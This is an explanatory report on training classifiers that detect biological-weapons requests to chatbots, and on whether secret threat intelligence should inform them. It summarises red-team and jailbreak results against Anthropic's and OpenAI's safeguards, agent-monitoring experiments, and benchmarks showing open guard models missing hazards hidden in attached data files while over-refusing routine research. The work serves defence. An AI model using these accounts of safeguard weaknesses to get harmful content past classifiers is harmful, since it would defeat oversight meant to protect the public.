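# Using secret threat information to train classifiers that detect biological misuse

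## What secret threat information is and how it reaches a classifier

A misuse classifier is a model that labels requests to an AI system, and the system's answers, as harmful or benign, so that the company running the system can block harmful content or send it to a reviewer. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, use such classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons. To build one, someone has to decide which biology requests are dangerous, and some of the knowledge behind that decision is itself dangerous. Suppose a government laboratory knows the obscure step at which most attempts to make a weapon fail. A classifier would be better if it recognised questions about that step, but the engineers who train it, the contractors who label its data and the users who probe it would come a little closer to learning what the step is.

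Restricted threat material is information about how people make or seek weapons that is classified by a government, controlled by law, or withheld by a private holder who considers it dangerous. How much of it a classifier needs depends on how the classifier works.

### From text to score to block

The classifier gives a piece of text a score, roughly the probability that the text is harmful. The operator sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a block or a review. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built with two classifiers, both trained largely on synthetic examples that a language model wrote to fit a set of written rules. One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the chatbot produces it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.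 If the estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. They also placed a classifier that uses little computation in front of one that uses more. The first classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to the second. It never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block a user's answer.

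OpenAI described a different arrangement in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its ChatGPT agent product of July 2025. A fast classifier decides only whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the content into a taxonomy whose main classes are weaponization, high-risk dual-use biology and low-risk dual-use biology. Dual-use work can serve both medicine and weapons. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), automated systems review the case after a block, people join in when needed, and the company may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. OpenAI kept the two tiers for its later GPT-5.6 models, according to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor.

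The two tiers require different knowledge. Any biology student can separate biology from other subjects, but separating low-risk from high-risk dual-use work requires knowing which steps matter to a weapon. If secret information helps anywhere, it probably helps there. It cannot resolve every case, because the classifier has only the text to go on, not the identity of the person who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a developer may struggle to tell from a chat about nuclear topics whether the user is a legitimate researcher or a would-be bomb-maker.

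### Detection, false alarms and base rates

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, and improving the classifier does not change it.

Take an invented service with one million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful. Its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine of the ten harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,990 benign ones, so a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation finds a harmful one less than 1% of the time. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

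*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is this small, almost all flagged requests are false alarms. Raising the detection rate to 100% catches one more harmful request and moves precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold moves it to about 8%. Secret information could therefore help either by exposing harmful requests that look innocent or by showing which alarming-looking requests are harmless. In public, people tend to argue about missed attacks, but false alarms may matter as much to reviewers.

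Developers set the threshold by targeting either the share of traffic a classifier flags or the share of relevant content it catches. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for the earlier design. Nearly all traffic is presumably benign, so these figures are close to false-positive rates. OpenAI instead required its topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing it caught 96.0%, with a precision of 73.7%.

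The reasoning model behind it had a harder task. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 83.8% of the harmful content with a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because the test set consisted largely of past misses and borderline cases, which are harder than everyday questions. The set also almost certainly had a much higher proportion of harmful content than real traffic does, which raises the measured precision.

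### Classifiers among the other safeguards

A classifier is one of several layers of protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists it alongside data filtering, which removes dangerous material before a model trains on it; refusal training, which teaches the model to decline; and access control, which limits who may use which capabilities. Filtering can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, further training can undo refusals, and identity checks deter legitimate users. The layers also depend on one another. When biosecurity specialists tried to get forbidden answers from ChatGPT agent, the model's own training led it to respond acceptably to 87.9% of a set of their hardest prompts, leaving about one in eight for the classifiers and other protections to stop. OpenAI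 was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted life scientists detailed dual-use answers while continuing to block weaponization help. Restricted material can inform more than one layer. For example, OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model and to build the monitors around it.

### What holders keep back, and why

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named the general problem. He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. He describes several forms, including data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon blueprint. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to do harm. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent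 possibility among facts that are already public, which spares an adversary the search. Bostrom expressly does not assess how common or serious these hazards are.

Five kinds of material matter for biological classifiers, and their holders have different reasons for silence.

Governments hold classified intelligence about how states and terrorist groups have tried to misuse biology, where they failed, and how officials found out. Publishing it could help imitators or expose a source. Only people with a security clearance may read it, which excludes most of a developer's staff.

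Governments also keep unclassified lists that officials are not free to publish, such as working lists of substances, suppliers or topics that worry them. The hazard is often that the selection draws attention to what officials fear, even though every entry may already be in a textbook.

Companies and universities often own export-controlled technical data. The law restricts access to this data based more on the recipient's nationality or location than on secrecy, so one engineer may lawfully read a file that a foreign colleague at the next desk may not.

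Private biosecurity groups withhold hazard data, including difficult test questions and assessments of which capabilities are dangerous, even where no law requires it. Because these groups use their own judgement and can set their own terms, they are easier for a developer to work with than a government, but the developer has no official standard to check them against.

The last kind of secret threat information comes from the developer itself, so a company can hold restricted material without receiving any from a government. Logs of attempted misuse and records of successful jailbreaks (prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards) would be useful to attackers, and the logs also raise questions of user privacy. Threat analysis produces more of this material. OpenAI worked with outside experts to identify how an attacker might proceed, and compiled a repository of dozens of tactics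 and techniques. It published a summary of its safeguards but kept details that might help an attacker in an internal report.

The reason for secrecy affects what a holder can safely release. If the information is secret to protect a human source, a careful paraphrase may remove the risk to that source. If the content itself is dangerous, a paraphrase is as harmful as the original, so the holder has to find a way to pass on less of it.

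### Five routes into a classifier

A route is the form in which restricted material reaches the classifier. Routes are easier to compare using a harmless example, in which a soft-drink company has a secret recipe and wants a chatbot's developer to detect people trying to reconstruct it.

**Raw examples** contain the most secret information. The company gives the developer pages of the recipe book and transcripts of past attempts to steal it, and the developer trains the classifier on them. Everyone with access to the training data can read the recipe, and the finished classifier may retain traces of it.

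**Rules or risk indicators** reveal less of the secret. The company writes a rule that any conversation combining flavour extraction with exact mixing temperatures is suspicious. The developer learns that temperature matters but not what the temperature is, and can then write its own practice conversations to fit the rule. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, gave Anthropic this kind of material in a curated set of nuclear risk indicators. More specific rules reveal more. Sharma and colleagues' sample rules for chemical weapons, which forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permit explanations of high-school chemistry, could have been written from general knowledge.

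With **expert labels**, the developer supplies the text and the holder only labels it. The developer writes 300 ordinary-looking questions about drinks, and the company's chemist marks each one "suspect" or "fine" without giving reasons. OpenAI had biology experts label its difficult test cases this way and compare their judgements. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that, for the nuclear classifier, NNSA confirmed whether the system had judged synthetic test prompts correctly.

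A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 300 of them carry at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of plain text. Even a few bits can be harmful, however. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of 32, and if the 32 are candidate approaches to a weapon, those answers are an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The risk therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions and whether they could choose ones whose answers would together reveal the secret.

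With a **hidden test set**, the company that holds the secret information runs the classifier on 100 of its own questions, on its own premises, and reports that the classifier caught 83. A score out of 100 reveals fewer than seven bits of information. The drawback is that the developer learns that the classifier missed 17 questions but not which ones, so it can't tell what to fix.

The closest biological case is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Before release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, assessed versions of the Astra model, including two with safeguards in place, and examined when they refused. The match is loose because SecureBio ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off, to see what the model could do at its best. Those scores therefore measure the model's dangerous capabilities rather than how well the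 safeguards work.

**Red-team feedback** can carry the least secret information. Red teamers are testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company's chemists try to get hints of the recipe past the filter and report that the filter becomes unreliable in long conversations. That report describes a fault in the filter and can leave out the recipe. But a full transcript of a successful attack is itself a raw example, so red-team feedback carries the least only if the testers are careful about what they hand back.

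The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with OpenAI along these lines since May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led the company to give its classifiers focused training. Most of the confidential material went from OpenAI to the government: unreleased safeguard prototypes, model versions without certain guardrails, internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also supplied the biological queries for the safeguard tests reported with ChatGPT agent. The collaboration is good evidence that outside testers can help a developer close gaps in a filter, though the account is OpenAI's own. It gives little support to the idea that secret knowledge of biological threats improves detection, because the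 testers did not need to share any.

Such knowledge could still matter in this route when someone has to judge whether an answer that got through is harmful. OpenAI reports that most expert red teamers lack the background to judge this for biological answers, while most biologists have little practice in attacking models. It pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

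## The argument for using it, and what would make the risk worth taking

Secret material is worth passing to a developer only if it improves a classifier in ways that public sources cannot. Advocates of sharing claim four improvements. The classifier could recognise threats that no public source describes. It could distinguish dangerous research from legitimate research more accurately, and so block fewer scientists. It could give most weight to what real attackers attempt. Officials could also test the finished classifier on cases its builders never saw.

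Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, makes the fullest national-security case in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Hersman writes that companies need government threat intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real data, and lists classifier design among the uses for it. The essay does not measure how much this intelligence would improve a classifier, so the four claims need checking one at a time.

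### What secret material could add

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that developers concentrate on a lone attacker who builds a pandemic virus and neglect states, terrorist groups and agents that do not spread from person to person. Making a toxin involves different technical steps from building a virus, so a classifier trained to spot questions about pandemic viruses may miss questions about a toxin. Hersman and Nelson blame the gap partly on companies' lack of classified intelligence, but developers could close much of it without secrets. Histories and textbooks describe toxins and non-contagious bacteria, and a developer could write synthetic prompts about them now. Secret material extends coverage only to methods that no public source connects with weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there are.

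Scientists would benefit most from a more exact boundary. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that the AI tools that speed up drug discovery also cut the expertise, time and cost of making biological weapons. A classifier that blocks broadly therefore also blocks medical research. A government that knows an approach is a dead end could tell the developer to stop blocking questions about it, and one that knows which step is hard could help the developer narrow the block to that step. The nuclear risk indicators from NNSA served this purpose, although Anthropic found that the resulting classifier still flagged some harmless chats about the news. A narrow block can also give the secret away, because if a classifier refuses questions about one step and answers questions about the steps around it, the pattern of refusals points to that step. A broader block hides the secret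 better but frustrates more scientists.

Governments have their clearest advantage in knowing what attackers try. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that they have distinctive knowledge of the plans and intentions of threat actors. They can also pass on a ranking cheaply: putting ten categories of threat in order takes about 22 bits, less than three characters of plain text. (It is still an attention hazard.)

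The weakness is that there are few cases to rank. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a public database to count 130 recorded attempts by violent non-state actors to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. Righetti warns that such databases probably over-count successes, which are easier to observe. Classified files presumably hold more cases, but attempts from before chatbots existed may be a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot. The developer's own logs are better evidence of that than anything a government holds.

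Hidden tests guard against a different failure, in which a classifier scores well on its developers' questions but misses whatever they did not think of. This can happen because developers tend to write test questions with the same assumptions that shaped their training examples. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, wants the US national laboratories and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, to continue using classified datasets to evaluate models' chemical and biological risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose parameters anyone can download, likewise proposes that government AI security institutes use classified data to shape evaluations. Both proposals concern what a model can do, but officials could test a classifier on the same data. They would need a lot of it, because if one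 classifier catches 85 of 100 hidden questions and its successor catches 90, chance could easily explain the difference.

Of the four, ranking and hidden testing have the stronger case because officials can provide both without handing over technical detail, whereas wider coverage and a sharper boundary require the dangerous content itself.

### Reasons to doubt it

Most of the relevant biology is already public. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early studies and concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack above what the internet already allowed. They cited a US government commission that had reached a similar view in January 2024. The models in those studies are now several generations old, but regardless of the model, developers can find the same public information as attackers and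 train a classifier on it.

The public record often doesn't identify which published results are the most worrying. Righetti notes that this is not obvious, and that public reviews try to redact it. A forum post, *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, answers the objection that everything is in Google Scholar by treating capability as a matter of how much effort something takes, since public information can still be hard to find. A list of the worrying results would save the developer that effort, but it would do the same for an attacker if it leaked.

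Another problem is that few users will ask about a method known only to governments, so a classifier trained to recognise it would have little to catch. Insiders and state programmes are exceptions, because they may already know the secret. Others may run into it unknowingly. If most attempts fail at the same obscure step, anyone who gets that far will ask why the procedure isn't working. But a classifier that blocks all troubleshooting of dangerous procedures would probably catch that question without being trained on secret information.

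The last doubt is that the classifier would have no secret answer to intercept, because a chatbot whose model has never seen a secret cannot simply repeat it. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) note more generally that the data used to train a biological model is closely tied to what it can do, including what worries biosecurity specialists. Some developers have therefore left data out. Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, was built without data on viruses that infect humans. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability of the kind the exclusion was meant to prevent. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked with Black on the data proposal, has the same worry about risky data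 that remains on the web. But outsiders can only add data they can get. If a government really has kept a fact secret, they cannot train it back into a model, so the doubt remains.

### What a model can work out for itself

The reply is that a capable model may derive a secret, or assemble it from published pieces, without ever having seen it. The best-known example is from chemistry. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new. According to the Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, most of the new compounds were not on any government watch-list. A classifier built from those lists would have missed them, so a model can derive threats that neither its developers nor the holders of secrets know about.

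Turning a candidate on a computer into a weapon takes much more work, and that work may be harder in biology. Chan and colleagues find no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then made and tested. Righetti treats assembling sensitive results from separate papers as something future systems might do.

The strength of the reply depends on the kind of secret. It is strongest for scientific relationships that follow from published results, and becomes stronger there as models improve. It probably also holds for many selections, because a model trained on the literature can identify the most alarming results, and its list may overlap heavily with a government's. The reply is weaker for measurements that took a laboratory programme to obtain, since a model can narrow the possibilities but cannot confirm the answer. It fails for intelligence about people and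 events, because nobody can use published biology to work out the name of a supplier, the details of a failed plot or how officials discovered it.

If a chatbot can derive a dangerous fact, the developer can also have the model derive it in-house and train a classifier on the result, without a government's help. The developer lacks confirmation that the derivation is right, but expert labels or a hidden test can supply that at far lower risk than raw examples. The chatbot won't, however, produce intelligence about past plots by itself. That intelligence is useful to a classifier mainly for ranking.

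### A rule for deciding

Suppose that *n* serious attempts a year reach a service, that a missed attempt leads to harm with probability *p*, and that the harm has size *H*. If secret material raises the detection rate by *g*, the classifier catches *gn* more attempts a year and prevents, on average, *gnpH* of harm. Against this stands a leak, with probability *q* a year and harm *L*. Using the material is worthwhile if

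*g* × *n* × *p* × *H* > *q* × *L*.

Both harms can be measured in deaths or in money, as long as the unit is the same. The break-even leak probability is *gnp* ÷ (*L*/*H*), so the harms affect it only through their ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. The material raises the classifier's detection rate from 85% to 90%. There are 20 serious attempts a year, and each missed attempt has a 0.001 chance of leading to an attack. The better classifier catches one more attempt a year, which prevents an average of one attack every thousand years. If a leak is one tenth as harmful as an attack, sharing the material reduces expected harm only if the probability of a leak is below 0.001 / 0.1, or 1% a year.

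Changing the gain and the harm of a leak, with the other inputs fixed, moves the break-even a long way:

| Gain in detection rate | Leak 1/100 as harmful as an attack | Leak 1/10 as harmful | Leak equally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% a year | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |

The highest entry is 2,000 times the lowest. The choice of route affects both the gain and the harm from a leak, since raw examples may bring the largest gain but would also do the most harm if leaked. A route that conveys little information can still be the better choice. With a gain of only 0.01 and a leak one hundredth as harmful as an attack, the developer can tolerate a 2% chance of a leak each year, twice as much as in the main example.

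The rule is easy to misuse. A leak is permanent, so *L* has to include harm in all later years, while the gain lasts only until the classifier goes out of date. The term *p* should count only harm that blocking would have prevented. Blocking does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have released most biological AI tools with open weights. The rule also omits the benefit to scientists whom a more precise classifier would no longer block by mistake, which belongs on the left-hand side.

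Researchers have measured some gains from extra training data and some leaks from trained models. The other inputs are mostly matters of judgement, and Righetti offers the most explicit published estimates. In the invented example, *n* × *p* is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of an attack each year if the classifier caught nothing. Righetti puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15% today, and at 1.0% if AI systems could coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no further safeguards. A classifier can remove at most the difference of 0.85 percentage points. Replacing the invented 2% with this figure lowers the break-even from 1% to about 0.4%.

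Even this estimate is uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI-assisted figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.6%. Righetti's estimate covers only one scenario, so the total risk from biological misuse should be higher.

### How much models help novices and experts

Righetti's higher figure assumes, among other things, a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree to synthesise a virus. Righetti was later a senior author of a related trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading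 chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots lowered it, to 2.62.

Results for computer-based work are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. The novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, and the chatbots alone often did better than the novices using them. Anthropic reports a similar advantage in trials where people drafted plans for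 acquiring a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, though they cite a later analysis according to which the practical barriers are overstated.

If physical work remains the bottleneck, a novice's request that the classifier misses seldom leads to harm, so *p* and the benefit of a better classifier are both small. That inference is already becoming outdated, because both studies used models from 2025. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows scores on biosecurity-relevant tests rising across successive models since then. Better tests may not resolve the question soon, because the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that variable biological data and hands-on skill make the benefit from AI hard to quantify.

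Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. At the time, Anthropic applied its real-time biological classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family, which 11% of the participants used. The finding therefore suggests that ordinary safeguards had plenty of room to improve, but it is weak evidence of how much secret information would improve classifiers.

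Experts affect *L*, the other side of the rule. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give specialists speed and breadth more than new ability, and expect organised groups to turn information into action by pooling skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms, though a small improvement to a large programme could matter more. Specialists, organised groups and states could also do the most with a leaked technical detail. A classifier that mainly stops novices could therefore put at risk a secret that mainly helps experts, which would make *L* larger than a count of blocked novices would suggest.

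### Who wants the material shared

National-security writers mostly favour sharing, within limits. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends channels for sharing threat information with industry at suitable classification levels. CSET supports sharing but warns that some intelligence may be too sensitive to pass on. Hersman wants a permanent centre for the exchange, but would limit the most sensitive material to a small group of cleared experts and calls wide circulation inside AI companies "not realistic or appropriate".

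Biosecurity specialists are less united. Nelson, who wrote with Hersman, wants classified intelligence combined with companies' data. SecureBio asks for independent testing, standard measures of biological capability and rules that keep advanced capabilities from unverified users. Pannu wants to stop anonymous posting of risky data but keep the data available to legitimate researchers. SecureBio's and Pannu's measures don't require developers to see government secrets. If these measures work, fewer serious attempts at misuse will reach the classifier, so training it on secret information will help less.

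## Training experiments: how much sensitive data a classifier needs

The break-even rule depends on *g*, the increase in detection from training on secret material. Estimating *g* requires knowing how well a classifier performs without that material. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which has published two detailed accounts of classifiers it trained on written rules and synthetic examples.

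### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues call their written rules a constitution, and they published the one they used for chemical weapons. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering chemicals listed in the public schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harmless part is longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, water purification and many topics unrelated to chemistry. It also includes crimes such as fraud and computer hacking, because this classifier only had to detect chemical weapons content and other safeguards could handle those crimes.

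The team turned the rules into examples using a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to comply with any request. This model wrote questions under each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed answers that were really refusals. The team then augmented the data by rewriting each example in many ways without changing its meaning, for instance by translating it, paraphrasing it or putting it into the style of a known jailbreak. They added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tuned a Claude model on the whole collection.

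This process requires no secret information, but the training set is still sensitive because it may contain a helpful-only model's correct answers to harmful questions, which the developer has to guard. The method is also limited because a rule can name a topic, but the examples generated under it contain only information the model learned in training or can derive.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic first invited 405 outsiders to break an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.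 However, this version was far too strict to release because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

The team then trained smaller classifiers on the chemical-weapons constitution and set their thresholds to keep false positives within limits. The guarded model refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In 1.17% of attempts in a separate check, the output classifier stopped the answer only after harmful content had got through. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

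These results are good evidence that a classifier trained without secrets can detect disguised requests, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar threats. Anthropic chose the questions that attackers disguised in advance, its rules covered them, and it selected the red team's ten so that outsiders could safely read them. The grading was similarly limited because a language model judged whether each answer was harmful by comparing it with a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. A method known only to a government would not have been among the questions, and the grader could not have used the checklist to recognise it in an answer.

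### What the harmless rules added

Sharma and colleagues also retrained the classifiers without the synthetic examples from the harmless constitution, while keeping the ordinary harmless conversations. They found that including the synthetic examples improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%.

Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch harmful requests because they let the developer lower the threshold for flagging text. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms has to set the threshold above the scores of nearly all harmless text. If the classifier gives school chemistry a high score, the threshold has to be high too, and many harmful requests score below it and are missed. Once the classifier has learned to score school chemistry low, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more harmful requests. These rules took no special knowledge to write, and they brought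 one of the larger gains in the study.

The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much more difficult science questions. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests to Sharma and colleagues that the small ones were not capable enough in chemistry. The questions are public and harmless, so a classifier does not need secret information to learn to allow them.

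### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues kept the same way of making training data and changed the classifier. In their final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The model already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. During a month's trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weights.

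The table compares this design with earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
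| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large, but the safety ranking of the designs is less certain. Together the three newer designs had eight serious vulnerabilities in about a million attempts, less than half the rate of the older pair, but chance could easily explain the differences among the three. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The fall in refusals is also smaller than comparing 0.05% with Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and tuned it the same way as the newer ones, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

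All four designs were trained on synthetic data, so the improvement came from engineering. Sharma and colleagues found that larger training sets made their classifiers more robust, but Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their synthetic examples and saw no benefit from using more. They suggest improving the training data with automated red teaming, examples that resemble real traffic, and synthetic examples that target the boundary between harmful and harmless. A developer can do all of this alone. But as before, the tests contained no secret threats.

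### Learning about one danger from another

Secret examples would add less if a classifier trained on public ones could recognise threats that the public examples don't contain. Martin and Roger (2026) measured this kind of transfer in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*. Both worked with Anthropic, but they used Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained the models to answer questions about a piece of text, such as whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack, by replying 1 for yes or 0 for no.

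The target task was monitoring AI agents by judging, from a record of a coding job, whether the agent had also done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. Martin and Roger trained some models on this task and others only on cyberattack conversations, only on chemical-weapons conversations generated from Sharma and colleagues' constitution, or only on film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable. They then gave all the models the same test, which used agent settings that none of the models had been trained on.

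The score was the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen dangerous record above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5. If *A*₀ is the untrained model's score, *A*ₜ the score after training on the target task and *A*ₓ the score after training on another subject, the share of the gain recovered is

(*A*ₓ − *A*₀) / (*A*ₜ − *A*₀).

For cyberattacks this share was 75%. As a hypothetical example, if training on the target task raised the score from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyberattacks alone would raise it to 0.89. The other subjects transferred less well, and Martin and Roger attribute the difference to how closely each subject resembles the target task.

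They also tried mixing subjects, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a little restricted material and plenty of public material. They combined the target examples with growing numbers of cyberattack examples and gave each kind its own question. The model was still improving when the cyberattack examples outnumbered the target ones by 14 to 1, although one might have expected it to become a plain cyberattack classifier by then. A developer with 1,000 restricted examples might therefore benefit from adding 14,000 public ones. But the decision about secrets is whether 1,000 restricted examples are worth adding to the 14,000 public ones. The quarter of the gain that cyberattack training did not recover is a better guide to that decision, though a rough one.

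Transfer can also be too broad. A model trained to spot cyberattacks flagged chemical weapons and misinformation too, although it was asked only about cyberattacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. In a related failure, when they asked a trained model whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the kinds of harmful conversation it had learned to flag. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems but made the model slightly worse at the original task. In a biological classifier, overflowing might help detect a secret method that resembled a public one, but it would also block vaccine research that resembled either.

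In another experiment, Martin and Roger had a model reason at length about each record and give a verdict, then used these verdicts as labels to train the model to give quick one-digit answers. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the correct labels. A developer could perhaps use this method to save experts' time on cases that a model can work out by reasoning, but not on cases that depend on a fact the model has no way to find out.

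The 75% figure and the 14-to-1 result both come from experiments on monitoring AI agents, and most of those experiments used one family of models. None dealt with biological misuse, so applying the results to biology is an inference. An agent's misbehavior during a coding job has a good deal in common with a cyberattack, but nobody outside government can tell whether secret biological methods have as much in common with public ones.

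### How open guard models do on biology

Guard models are general-purpose misuse classifiers that a company can add to its own AI product, and several are free to download. To see how they handle biology, a tester needs examples of both dangerous and legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) provides 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks with a concealed hazard. A team of 14 experts wrote them, usually hiding the hazard in an attached data file so that the request's wording looks innocent. When Wintermute and colleagues ran the tasks on commercial AI systems, many systems refused the routine tasks at least as often as the red-team tasks.

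LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a post from a company whose staff co-wrote the benchmark, covers six open guards. LatchBio gave each one 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones, with the contents of the data files pasted in, and took the majority verdict of three runs. It published both rates for four of the guards:

| Guard model | Concealed hazards flagged | Routine research flagged |
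|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A guard that flagged tasks at random would have about the same figure in both columns. Only Llama Guard 4 flagged hazards noticeably more often than routine research, and with so few tasks even that gap could be luck. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28%, which does not fit its own two rates. They imply about 52%.)

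The categories Llama Guard 4 assigned make its results look even worse. It applied the category that includes biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research and three times to real hazards. It labeled most of the hazards it caught as code interpreter abuse, apparently because the text contained a script or a sequence file. The routine tasks that the guards refused most often all named a well-known disease or hazard.

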